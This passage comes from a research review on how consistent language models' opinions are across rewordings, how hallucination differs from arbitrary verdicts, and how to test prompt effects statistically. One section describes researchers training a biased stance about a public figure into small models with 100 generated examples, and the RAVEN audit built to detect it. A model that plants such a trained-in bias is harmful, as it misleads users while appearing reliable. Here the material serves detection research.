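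Settings other than wording also affect the results. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, used the World Values Survey in three languages and found that the results depended significantly on whether the model answered directly or reasoned step by step first, and on whether it used greedy decoding or sampling.

### Newer and larger models

Much of the evidence for unstable opinions comes from older or smaller models. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which larger models were generally more robust, though all the models remained sensitive to paraphrasing and the order of options. One of these studies, by Ceron and colleagues, also included edits that reverse a statement's meaning. If a model agrees both that a town should build a tramway and that it should not, it has contradicted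 itself, but a measure of spread applied to the word "agree" would miss this because the recorded answer is the same both times.

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, an 18-item questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Each model completed it ten times on a six-point scale, and its scores varied little between runs. The results suggest that some opinions of recent models are quite stable under repeated sampling, but they don't show how the ratings would respond to rewording.

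These results don't necessarily conflict with those in *Do LLMs Have Values?*. One differing answer out of five makes a question count as inconsistent, whereas a small change in a rating barely affects an average. The models and questions also differ. Ratings also don't measure whether the same models would give stable reasons in free text.

Researchers can also get more stable results by combining many choices. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes work by Mazeika and colleagues, who fitted mathematical models to language models' preferences. The fitted preferences stayed coherent when the researchers changed the phrasing or option labels, translated the prompts into seven languages, or put unrelated text before them, but questionnaire results shifted with the language and the answer options. Part of the difference may be that a fitted model combines many choices, so changes in individual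 answers partly cancel out, as they do in a benchmark's average accuracy.

### Twelve questions, thirty answers each

A small informal experiment with Google's Gemini measured how much free-text answers vary for three kinds of question. Four questions asked the model about its own subjective experience; four were open philosophical questions, such as whether people have free will; and four had checkable answers, such as a derivative or a proof that the square root of two is irrational. Gemini answered each question 30 times at temperature 0.7, in a new conversation each time.

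A language model reduced every answer to a short claim, so that differences in style would count for less. For the first eight questions, this was a stance and a brief reason. For the checkable ones, it was a conclusion and the method used to reach it. An embedding model turned the claims into vectors, and the experimenter averaged the cosine similarity over all 435 pairs of answers to each question:

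instability = 1 − (mean cosine similarity between pairs).

Mean instability was 0.343 for questions about the model's own experience, 0.192 for philosophical questions and 0.105 for checkable ones. The wording of each question was fixed, so these figures measure only how much answers to the same prompt vary.

The four questions about the model's experience each scored higher than any of the other eight. If the scores were unrelated to the kind of question, this would happen in only 1 of 495 random rankings on average, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the topic may not be the cause. The experimenter told Gemini to keep its attention on its own processing before each of these four questions and no others, and that instruction alone might have made the answers more varied. Asking the philosophical questions after the same instruction would have helped to separate its effect from that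 of the topic.

The evidence that philosophical questions are less stable than checkable ones is weaker (p = 0.057), and the two groups' scores overlap. For example, instability was 0.187 for a question about whether some code was correct and 0.181 for the question about free will. Gemini got the code question right all 30 times, so the spread in its answers must have come from something other than errors, perhaps from different explanations of the same conclusion.

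Thirty answers give a fairly good estimate of how unstable the answers to one question are, but they can't show how other questions of the same kind would behave. For that, each group has only four observations, all in English and from one model family. The experiment supports a hypothesis about questions on a model's own experience, but it provides little evidence about policy recommendations or book reviews, which it didn't include.

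### Opinion fuzzing

A proposal called "opinion fuzzing" would report variation like this as part of the answer. An evaluator would ask several models the same question in 4 to 20 wordings and have them answer from simulated perspectives, such as an expert's or a skeptic's. The name comes from software testing, where fuzzing means running a program on many varied inputs to find faults. The aim is to calculate an average and also to learn which models, wordings and perspectives produce different answers.

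The proposal illustrates this with a hypothetical forecast of whether solar capacity in the United States will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. One model, asked once, puts the probability at about 65%. The evaluator then tries 20 wordings on five models. GPT-5 gives about 45% when asked to answer as a policy analyst, and asking whether the target "is achievable" raises estimates by about 12 percentage points. Four answers above 90% assume that the government will carry out its climate legislation aggressively. After adjusting for such effects, the evaluator arrives at 55–65%. The numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence that the method improves forecasts.

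Finding the assumption behind the four high answers would let the reader judge whether it was reasonable. Adjusting for the word "achievable" is harder to justify. A target can be achievable and still unlikely, so the model may have answered a different question. If two wordings mean the same thing, the 12-point difference doesn't show which estimate is biased. An evaluator could settle that for forecasts by waiting until 2030, but no later event will reveal the correct verdict on the tramway.

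Telling a model to answer in a role adds spread, and how much depends on the roles the evaluator picks. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues told models "You are a philosopher", none of the four scores about the world changed. Telling them they were tax accountants produced small changes. On a separate 42-question worldview survey, the accountant role changed more answers than the philosopher role. Nobody has shown that the range of answers from such roles matches the range of opinion among real philosophers or accountants.

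Sampling several models doesn't give independent opinions either. The eight models in that study agreed on about half of the 119 positions in the worldview survey, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues warn that models share training data and methods. Models that learned the same falsehood could produce a narrow spread around it.

### Answers that are too much alike

On open-ended prompts, similarity between answers can be a bigger concern than variation. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, using sampling settings that allow plenty of variety. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models was 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a social media page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock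 Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Some passages matched word for word even when the request was paraphrased.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different ideas would be. Jiang and colleagues use a reference of 0.1 to 0.2, the similarity of randomly paired responses, nearly all of which answer different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this reference is too low, because two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. When they compared responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", the median similarity was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they identified the ideas.

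Some repetition remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses included a river. But nobody has measured how much people's answers to the same requests vary. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot but dropped it because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

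This also makes the Gemini experiment's scores harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.70 corresponds to an instability of 0.30, so on this scale a score of about 0.3 could mean that answers express entirely different ideas. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different embedding models and one compared full responses while the other compared short claims. An instability score therefore needs a reference value for its own topic and embedding model.

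Schaeffer and colleagues increased measured diversity by changing the prompt, for example by asking for an "unexpected" source of inspiration or telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. With the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of the responses that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. The prompts were requests for something new, so they aren't rewordings in the sense used here. But the experiment shows that an instruction about style can widen the spread even when accuracy isn't at stake, since a metaphor about a river is no better supported by evidence than one about a thief.

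### Can training narrow the range of opinions?

Jiang and colleagues cite earlier studies that link the loss of variety to training on synthetic text, insufficiently varied data, and alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and human preferences. Their own experiment doesn't identify the cause. Lopez-Sola and colleagues examined the effect of alignment more directly by comparing versions of Llama 3.1 70B from before and after it. The model's ratings of how good, safe and alive the world is were within the human range before alignment and significantly lower afterward. This shows that training can change a model's stance, but not that it made the answers less varied.

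Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, trained a stance into four small open models. They used 100 question-answer pairs about a public figure, all with negative answers, and 100 pairs on unrelated topics with mixed sentiment. After training, 88% of Mistral 7B's answers about that person were negative, compared with 73% to 81% for the other three models. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training answers and also judged the sentiment, so its ratings might have favored wording it had produced itself.

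Their auditing method, RAVEN, treats unusually uniform answers on sensitive topics as suspicious if other models disagree. The researchers wrote 360 prompts on twelve topics, including vaccination, immigration and Tesla. Five models, including GPT-4o, answered each prompt six times at temperature 0.7. A program clustered each model's six answers by meaning, computed their semantic entropy, and then compared the most common answer with those of the other four models. The suspicion score is

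S = 0.4 × confidence + 0.6 × divergence.

Confidence and divergence both run from 0 to 100. Confidence is 100 when all six answers fall into one cluster, and divergence depends on how many other models disagree and by how much. A model with unanimous answers and a divergence of 75 scores 85, the minimum for a reported case. RAVEN also requires an entropy of at most 0.3 and disagreement from at least 60% of the other models, which means at least three of the four. If even one of the six answers differs, the entropy is at least 0.45 in natural logarithms, or 0.65 bits, so only unanimous answers can pass.

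Min and colleagues report suspicious behavior on nine of the twelve topics, but their table of cases with scores of at least 85 lists only 12 of the 1,800 combinations of model and prompt, across eight topics. In one case, Mistral 7B replied every time that there are no valid philosophical arguments for uncertainty about vaccines, while the other models mentioned skepticism or the precautionary principle. In another, GPT-4o consistently objected that a middle-ground climate policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings.

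Min and colleagues describe such patterns as robust to paraphrasing, but the score doesn't test this directly. RAVEN computes entropy separately for each prompt, so it measures how much the answers to a single prompt vary. Six samples are also too few to show that a model always gives the same answer. If it gave one answer 90% of the time, all six would still agree in 53% of tests.

RAVEN flagged between 71% and 100% of the relevant prompts for the models with the trained-in stance, while suspicion scores stayed low for the original models and for controls trained on shuffled labels. Given the same answers, a hallucination detector that treats low entropy as a sign of reliability would have rated the newly trained models as more reliable on this person, although they had learned a negative tone from 100 generated answers and had gained no better evidence. A model trained to favor public transport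 might likewise recommend the tramway under every wording, whatever the evidence.

Uniform answers don't prove bias, either. Min and colleagues treat a flag as a reason for human review and say that flagging doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. A model that consistently rejects a popular myth could be flagged because the other models repeat the myth. If all five models recommend the tramway and cite the same invented study, their divergence is zero and RAVEN flags none of them.

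## Which differences between answers count as hallucination?

Suppose a model answers the tramway question ten times in each of two wordings, recommending the tramway in eleven answers and rejecting it in nine. That split doesn't show that the model made a mistake. Answers to a subjective question can differ for at least four reasons, and only one of them necessarily involves a false statement.

### Four reasons for different answers

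A question may have more than one acceptable answer. If the evidence about trams in small towns is mixed, a careful planner could argue either way, and so could a model, provided its facts are right. This can happen even with questions that sound factual. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) uses a dataset that accepts both "yes" and "no" as answers to "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" The collapse of Roman institutions supports "yes", and intellectual progress in the Islamic world and under the Carolingians supports "no".

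The question may also be ambiguous about how many of the car lanes would be given up, so "yes" to some and "no" to all could both be honest answers.

The model's judgement may instead follow irrelevant wording. Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, a Royal Society news release, describes a study in which small changes, such as labelling the options "Case 1" instead of "(A)", strongly influenced models' answers to moral dilemmas. Half the scenarios in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* are clear-cut, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. If a model changes its choice in one of these when the wording changes, nobody can defend the change by saying that both options are acceptable. That defense is available for the tramway question, which makes the fault harder to spot there.

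Finally, the model may invent facts, such as the 2019 study of forty French towns. Only this is hallucination in the ordinary sense.

The counts of verdicts often can't tell an evaluator which reason applies. All four cases below produce eleven answers for and nine against.

| Reason for the difference | Wording A (for/against) | Wording B (for/against) | Must some answers be false? |
|---|---|---|---|
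| Both verdicts are acceptable | 6/4 | 5/5 | No |
| Each wording suggests a different meaning | 9/1 | 2/8 | No |
| The judgement follows irrelevant wording | 9/1 | 2/8 | No |
| The model invents evidence for trams under A and against them under B | 9/1 | 2/8 | Yes |

If the counts differ greatly between wordings, the model is probably not just alternating between acceptable verdicts. The other three reasons can all produce the same counts, so someone has to read the answers and compare the meanings of the two prompts.

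*Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* (2025) separates some of these reasons by experiment, dividing the variation in a model's output into shares due to the user's purpose, the wording of the prompt and the model's own instability. Variation due to purpose can be a good sign, since a mayor who wants less traffic and one who wants more shoppers should perhaps get different advice. Purpose accounted for a greater share of the variation in larger models, but their advantage in robustness was often modest and did not hold in every domain. These shares don't measure whether the advice is true.

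### Is an arbitrary verdict a hallucination?

There is a serious case for counting a verdict as hallucination if it reverses when the prompt is reworded. An answer that begins "After weighing the costs and benefits, the town should go ahead" implies that the costs and benefits decided the matter. If changing a label from "(A)" to "Case 1" reverses the verdict, they didn't decide it, and the model has presented an arbitrary verdict as a considered one. The reader can't detect this from a single answer, just as they can't detect an invented study without looking it up. A council that builds a tramway on arbitrary advice might also lose far more than one that repeats a wrong date. Hallucination here includes unsupported content as well as false content, and the verdict arguably lacks the support the answer claims for it. Ganesh and colleagues make the related argument that evaluators who test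 only for correctness can't distinguish harms such as misinformation and the erosion of trust.

The reply is that an arbitrary verdict need not be false. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two defensible plans has been careless but hasn't said anything untrue. Whatever caused the model to pick its verdict, the reasons it gives may all be accurate and may support the verdict fairly well. The fault is also an inconsistency between two answers, each of which may contain no errors. An evaluator who counted such reversals as hallucinations could give the same score to a model that changes its verdict as to one that makes up facts, although fact-checking helps only with the made-up facts.

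The reply seems right about the verdict itself. The case for counting a reversal as hallucination is stronger when the answer describes how the model reached its verdict. If a model writes "I would recommend this however you phrased the question", rewording the question could prove that claim false. But most answers only imply such a claim, so it seems best to call reversals under irrelevant changes in wording unreliability and to report them separately. For someone who wants advice rather than facts, unreliability may well be a worse problem than hallucination.

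### Why uncertainty measures struggle

Many hallucination detectors treat the spread of a model's answers as a measure of its uncertainty, and treat uncertainty as a sign of error. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why this works when a question has one right answer and can fail when it has several. In their examples, the question of which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack has one right answer, insulin, while a request to name a medication for type 2 diabetes has several good ones.

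Let p\* be the true distribution of answers and p the model's. The cross-entropy between them has two parts:

cross-entropy = H(p\*) + D(p\* ‖ p).

H(p\*) is the variety that belongs to the question, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from before, and here it measures how far the model departs from the truth. They call it epistemic uncertainty. (These aren't the quantities that Cox and colleagues call by the same names.)

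If only one answer is right, H(p\*) is zero and D is −log₂ of the probability the model gives that answer. Suppose a model spreads its answers evenly over four possible opening years for a tramway. If one of those years is right, it has a probability of 25%, so D is 2 bits. If none is right, D is even larger. A wide spread therefore guarantees a large error, while a narrow spread usually, though not always, means a small error if the model is accurate on average.

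When several answers can be right, a wide spread no longer guarantees hallucination. Suppose a model answers "for" 60% of the time and "against" 40%. If the true distribution is also 60/40, D is zero. If the only right answer is "against", D is −log₂ 0.4, or 1.32 bits. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those answers can distinguish them. The same argument works for any number of answers, K. The true distribution might match the model's exactly, or the only right answer might be the one the model gives least often. That answer has a probability of at most 1/K, so D would be at least log₂ K.

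Collecting answers to several wordings doesn't avoid the problem. Tomov and colleagues also apply the entropy formula for between-prompt spread to groups of models, with models in place of wordings, and find the same weakness. If two wordings produce splits of 10/0 and 0/10, between-prompt spread is at its maximum, but the pooled answers exactly match an even split of informed opinion. That match doesn't help a user who asks in only one wording and gets the same verdict every time.

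To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known p\*, so they counted how often each correct answer appears with the question's keywords in Wikipedia. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, and they converted these to probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They built two datasets this way, with 468 and 2,553 questions, and tested six versions of small open models. The score below is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the larger D also has the higher semantic entropy, so random guessing would score 0.5.

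| Questions | Gemma 3 12B, before instruction training | All six models |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer (TriviaQA) | 0.91 | 0.73–0.91 |
| Several right answers (MAQA\*) | 0.55 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA\*) | 0.66 | 0.57–0.67 |

These scores don't measure hallucination directly. A model that always answered "oxygen" would never be wrong, but its D would be infinite because it gives "heat" and "fuel" no probability. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that language models haven't been shown to approach Wikipedia's frequencies, even with unlimited data. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on those frequencies, because in its bad case at least half of the model's answers are wrong.

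Staliūnaitė and colleagues looked at errors instead, using models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Answers with high uncertainty scores were wrong much more often than those with low scores when the question was unambiguous, but the error rate changed little with the score when the question was ambiguous. An evaluator also couldn't easily use spread to find the ambiguous questions. On AmbigQA, semantic entropy from Llama 3.1 8B separated ambiguous questions from others with an AUROC of only 0.54, compared with 0.73 using the model's internal states. Adding information about ambiguity to the error predictor made it better at picking out answers to discard.

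Ambiguity may still be the easier problem. *MAQA* (2024) reports that uncertainty measures lost less accuracy on ambiguous questions than on questions with several right answers, probably because most ambiguous questions call for a single answer once the meaning is clear. Tomov and colleagues' semantic entropy scores fit this pattern. A finely balanced verdict on a tramway is more like a question with several right answers, since clarifying the question wouldn't leave just one acceptable answer.

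### Measuring the question separately

One way to avoid the problem is to look for ambiguity in the question before the model answers it. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) have a model list ways to clarify a question. For "When did the series The Office end?", it might list the American and British versions. A model then groups the clarifications that mean the same thing, and a program computes the entropy of the groups.

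Earlier methods also have the model answer each clarification, then compare the answers. Nahum and colleagues prove that this can exaggerate ambiguity. If two clarifications mean the same thing but their wording leads the model to different answers, the estimated ambiguity is above zero even for a perfectly clear question. These methods can also miss real ambiguity if the model gives the same guess for every interpretation.

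Detection improved slightly without the answers. The average AUROC over three benchmarks was 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used them. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the low scores aren't just a weakness of small models. The approach also leaves out questions that are clear but have several valid answers.

In *Semantic Volume*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the spread of embedding vectors to measure uncertainty in both the question and the model's answers. To test the question, they have Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 20 rewordings of it and use an embedding model to convert these into unit-length vectors. To test the model, they sample 20 answers to the question and convert those into vectors too. A large spread indicates uncertainty.

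The measure of spread is based on the volume of a shape whose sides are the vectors. Two vectors form a parallelogram, three form a slanted box, and more form the equivalent shape in higher dimensions. The volume shrinks as the vectors point in closer directions. For two vectors with a cosine similarity of c, the squared volume is 1 − c², so a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.19 and 0.5 gives 0.75. Li and colleagues first reduce the number of dimensions, then take the logarithm of the squared volume. They choose the threshold for "uncertain" using 100 labelled examples.

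| What the method detects | Dataset | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | CLAMBER | 58.0% | 69.1 |
| Ambiguous questions | AmbigQA | 55.7% | 67.6 |
| Wrong answers | TriviaQA | 72.4% | 75.5 |
| Wrong answers | SQuAD | 64.7% | 71.2 |

Semantic Volume beat every baseline that Li and colleagues list for these tests, but its results for detecting ambiguous questions are weak. Half the questions in each dataset are ambiguous, so a program that labeled every question ambiguous would have an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.7. Semantic Volume did better at detecting wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.797 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.739 for semantic entropy. The answers in the table came from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model.

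These tests don't show that the method can separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because Li and colleagues tested each kind on different datasets. A proper test would use questions labelled both for ambiguity and for whether the model knows the answer. The method also doesn't detect judgements that depend on irrelevant wording, because the model never answers the 20 rewordings. Li and colleagues exclude confident errors from their scope and suggest finding them by fact-checking.

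### When the prompt permits invention

Sometimes a user wants the model to make things up. If the prompt asks for a newspaper column from 2040 about the new tramway, the model may invent a shopkeeper and her earnings. Ten columns with ten different shopkeepers would contain no hallucination, though the same shopkeeper would be a hallucination if the model invented her for a report to the council.

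*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to 79 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model answered the same 80 prompts once. The tasks included solving a problem with a fixed set of tools and writing a story that stays within a sheet of facts. A program scored each response for several of the benchmark's seven kinds of imagination and ten kinds of hallucination. For the main version of the imagination score, it multiplied novelty by a number from 0 to 1 for how well the response kept to the prompt's limits. Content outside those limits, such as a call to a software function that doesn't exist, counted toward hallucination.

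The researchers correlated seven kinds of imagination with nine kinds of hallucination, using three versions of the scores, which gave 189 correlations. Only 23 passed their statistical controls, and 22 of those were negative. When they examined each prompt separately, models with higher imagination scores tended to have lower hallucination scores on all 55 prompts with enough variation, and the median rank correlation was −0.63.

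The evidence is mixed for Tang and colleagues' conclusion that imagination is an "antidote" to hallucination. The overall correlation between imagination and hallucination scores was −0.41, but shrank to −0.09 after they controlled for the models' general capability. They point out that their measure of capability is itself partly a measure of imagination, and that the 22 negative correlations each held up under the same control. But when two people rated the responses, the correlation between their ratings of imagination and hallucination was only −0.14.

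The scoring may also create part of the effect. Lowering the imagination score of responses that break the prompt's limits makes it harder for a response to score high on both imagination and hallucination. Another version of the scoring subtracts a multiple of each score from the other, which also lowers the correlation. The strongest correlation, −0.81, comes from that version, and only six of the 22 correlations come from scores without either adjustment. A safer conclusion is that models don't seem to need to hallucinate more to be imaginative.

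The study offers a usable rule for judging differences between answers, which is to check whether the prompt permits the invention. Human raters considered about a fifth of unsupported content permissible, and the share was similar for every kind of hallucination, from 18.7% to 22.8%. So an evaluator can't exempt a whole category, such as invented details, and has to check what each prompt allows. The study doesn't measure how much answers vary, because each model answered each prompt only once.

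### Checking the claims and leaving out the verdict

A more direct remedy is to split each answer into its verdict and its checkable claims, then verify the claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes Claimify, a program that does the splitting. It uses a language model to classify each sentence by whether it contains anything verifiable. If only part of a sentence is verifiable, the model rewrites the sentence to keep only that part. For example, "The town should build the tramway, because a 2019 study found that retail sales rose by 22%" should be reduced to the claim about the study.

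Some evaluators filter more strictly. The extraction prompt in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) excludes opinions, advice, speculation and any claim whose meaning depends on unresolved ambiguity. This keeps disagreements that arise for the first two reasons out of the hallucination count, but it can remove vague statements that mislead the reader.

Verifying the claims is harder than extracting them. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a method that extracts pairs of connected elements from each sentence, retrieves evidence, and uses a language model to judge the pairs against it. When two other models checked the extracted pairs, they labeled 10–13% as having no explicit basis in the sentence. The method's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each label) was 71–75% with two possible labels, depending on the judging model, and 54–58% with three.

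Those error rates produce many false flags when most claims are true. Suppose the answers about the tramway contain 200 claims, 20 of them false, and the checker is right 75% of the time on both true and false ones. It flags 15 of the false claims and 45 of the true ones, so three in four flags are mistakes. If an evaluator counts an answer as a hallucination when it contains at least one false claim, longer accurate answers are more likely to be wrongly flagged. An answer with ten true claims has only about a 6% chance of passing if the checker's errors are independent.

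Human checking isn't a perfect standard either. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts judged whether claims in AI-written news reports were true, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge was less reliable when it called claims false than when it confirmed them, but about 85% of its "false" labels were correct or defensible, so some apparent errors reflect real disagreement. *DeepFact* (2026) tested PhD-level specialists by hiding claims with known answers among others in research reports, and concluded that their unassisted checking was unreliable.

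Even a perfect check of each claim in an answer would not test the answer's overall verdict. A model might support a tramway under one wording, listing only true facts in its favor, and oppose it under another, listing only true facts against it. Every claim would pass, even though the wording had changed the verdict. Extracting the claims one by one also removes the reasoning that links them to the verdict, so the check can't assess whether the facts support it.

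Evaluators could check that support as a separate step. *Peerify* (2026) does something similar for objective and subjective claims in peer reviews of research papers. Its automated labels matched human consensus on about 90% of each type, which suggests that people can agree on how well a text supports a claim even when the claim is subjective. But none of the verifiers tested chose the right label, out of four, for more than 38% of the 300 hand-labelled claims, so for now a person would have to do most of the checking.

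### Comparing the model with people

Another remedy is to ask people the same question and see how much they disagree. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) applies this idea to two hand-labelled datasets. It treats the entropy of each item's labels as the item's true ambiguity, so an item on which everyone agrees has none.

An evaluator should compare the distribution of a model's answers directly with the distribution of experts' opinions, for example by total variation distance, rather than compare their entropies. Suppose 60 of 100 transport planners favor the tramway and 40 oppose it. The entropy of their opinions is 0.97 bits. If all of a model's answers favor the tramway, the entropy of the answers is 0, which would suggest that they are too uniform. But the entropy is 0.97 bits both when 60% of the answers favor the tramway and when only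 40% do. The total variation distance from the planners' opinions is 0 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

Even when the model's answers split the same way as the planners', the model switches sides from one answer to the next, while each planner may hold a firm view and repeat it when asked again. To find out whether the model reacts to irrelevant wording, the evaluator would need to give the planners both wordings too. If the share of planners in favor barely changes but the model goes from 9/1 to 2/8, a difference in meaning probably doesn't explain the model's shift. If the planners' answers also change, either the wordings differ in meaning or people are sensitive to irrelevant wording as well, and the evaluator can't tell which from the counts.

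Measuring human disagreement also doesn't establish what is true. People may disagree because some are misinformed, and a model could match their 60/40 split while citing an invented study in every answer. The baseline also depends on whom the evaluator asks. Shopkeepers on the main street may split differently from planners, and survey results can't be used to decide whose disagreement the model ought to match. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have compared a model's spread across rewordings with the disagreement among people who answered the same open-ended questions.

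## How can a real difference between prompts be told from chance?

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of supporting the tramway in each answer, whatever the wording of the prompt. If an evaluator collects ten answers to each of two wordings, the number in favor will differ between them 82.4% of the time by chance alone.

### How much divergence chance produces

Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this problem if the evaluator measures between-prompt spread with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The divergence is never negative, so chance differences in opposite directions add up instead of canceling.

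Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, worked out the size of this effect for banks that monitor credit risk models. If two samples come from the same distribution p, and the observed shares are p̂ and q̂, then in natural logarithms

JSD ≈ (1/8) Σ [p̂(a) − q̂(a)]² / p(a).

With two categories, the sum equals d² / [p(1 − p)], where p is the true share in favor and d is the difference between the two observed shares. For samples of m and n answers, the average of d² is p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n). The p(1 − p) cancels, which leaves

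average JSD ≈ (1/8)(1/m + 1/n).

With two answer categories and ten answers per prompt, the average divergence due to chance is about 0.025 nats, or 0.036 bits. An exact calculation for a model whose answers split evenly gives slightly more, 0.039 bits. With 100 answers per prompt, the average falls to about 0.004 bits. With K categories, it is K − 1 times as large as with two, so sorting answers into finer clusters raises the divergence even when the wording has no effect.

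An evaluator can estimate this bias and subtract it. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) suggests doing so by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed data. But the corrected value still varies by chance, so the evaluator also needs to know how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one.

### Shuffling the labels

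A permutation test can distinguish a real difference between prompts from chance without a formula for the distribution of the divergence. Its null hypothesis is that the wording makes no difference. If that is true, any other assignment of the labels "wording A" and "wording B" to the answers would have been equally likely.

The splits of 8/2 and 2/8 together contain ten answers for the tramway and ten against. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten answers get the label A. In 2,126 of these, A gets at least eight answers in favor, and in another 2,126 it gets at most two. The share of assignments at least as uneven as the real one is therefore 4,252 / 184,756, or 0.023. This share is the p-value, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

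| Wording A (for/against) | Wording B (for/against) | JSD in bits | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/4 | 4/6 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| 7/3 | 3/7 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 8/2 | 2/8 | 0.28 | 0.023 |
| 9/1 | 1/9 | 0.53 | 0.001 |
| 10/0 | 0/10 | 1 | 0.00001 |

Karasan and Hekimoğlu also give a faster test based on their formula, but they recommend at least 400 observations per sample and suggest permutation tests when counts are small. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) uses permutation tests to compare a model's answers with people's on each question, and an evaluator could compare a model's tramway verdicts with those of transport planners in the same way.

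### How many answers are enough?

Splits of 7/3 and 3/7 have a p-value of 0.18, so they could easily come from a model whose answers don't depend on the wording. They could also come from a model whose answers support the tramway 70% of the time under one wording and 30% under the other. With ten answers per wording, the test would detect even that large a difference only about 24% of the time. With only four answers per wording, the number Halperin used, nothing short of a complete reversal from 4/0 to 0/4 gives a p-value below 0.05.

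A standard approximation gives the number of answers per wording that an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of a significant result:

| True share in favor under A and B | Answers needed per wording |
|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | about 13 |
| 70% and 30% | about 28 |
| 60% and 40% | about 110 |
| 55% and 45% | about 410 |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | about 1,600 |

When the difference between prompts is fairly small, detecting one half as large requires a sample roughly four times the size. An evaluator who finds no significant difference should therefore report how large a difference the sample could have detected. Otherwise, a reader may take the result of a small experiment as evidence that the model is stable.

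### Testing free text

For free text without clear categories, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose distribution-based perturbation analysis. It combines a permutation test with embeddings:

1. The evaluator samples k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the changed one.
2. An embedding model converts the answers into vectors. A program computes the cosine similarity of every pair of answers to the original prompt, and of every pair with one answer from each prompt.
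3. The program compares these two sets of similarities, usually by their Jensen-Shannon divergence. The result, ω, is the effect size.
4. The program pools all 2k answers, randomly divides them into two new groups of k, and computes ω again. It does this B times. The p-value is (1 + c) / (1 + B), where c is the number of shuffles in which ω was at least as large as in the real data.

Suppose the similarity of two tramway answers is 1 if they reach the same verdict and 0 otherwise. With splits of 8/2 and 2/8, 29 of the 45 pairs within wording A agree (64%), as do 32 of the 100 pairs across the two wordings. ω is the divergence between these two sets of similarities, about 0.08 bits, whereas the divergence between the verdicts themselves is 0.28 bits. So ω isn't the between-prompt spread defined earlier, even though both come from the same formula. The p-value from all possible shuffles is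 still 0.023.

The program has to shuffle the answers rather than the similarities. Each answer to the original prompt appears in many pairs, so one odd answer lowers many similarities at once, and treating the similarities as independent would overstate the evidence. An earlier version of the method, in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), shuffled the similarities, but Rauba and colleagues now point out that this doesn't guarantee a valid test.

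A simpler test, Prompt Detective, averages the vectors for each prompt's answers and compares the two averages. *Don't Change My View* (2025) adapts it to look for ideological bias. But the averages might barely differ if one wording always produced moderate answers and the other produced equal numbers of strong answers on each side. Comparing individual pairs of answers is more likely to reveal this difference.

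### Results that depend on the embedding

In their main experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a medical question, then asked it again after telling them to act in a certain role. They expected the answers to stay the same for four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, but to change for a comedian, a child, a robot from the future and a reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The table shows how many of the comparisons were significant at the 0.05 level.

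| Models | Medical roles | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Seven smaller models | 7 of 28 | 6 of 28 |

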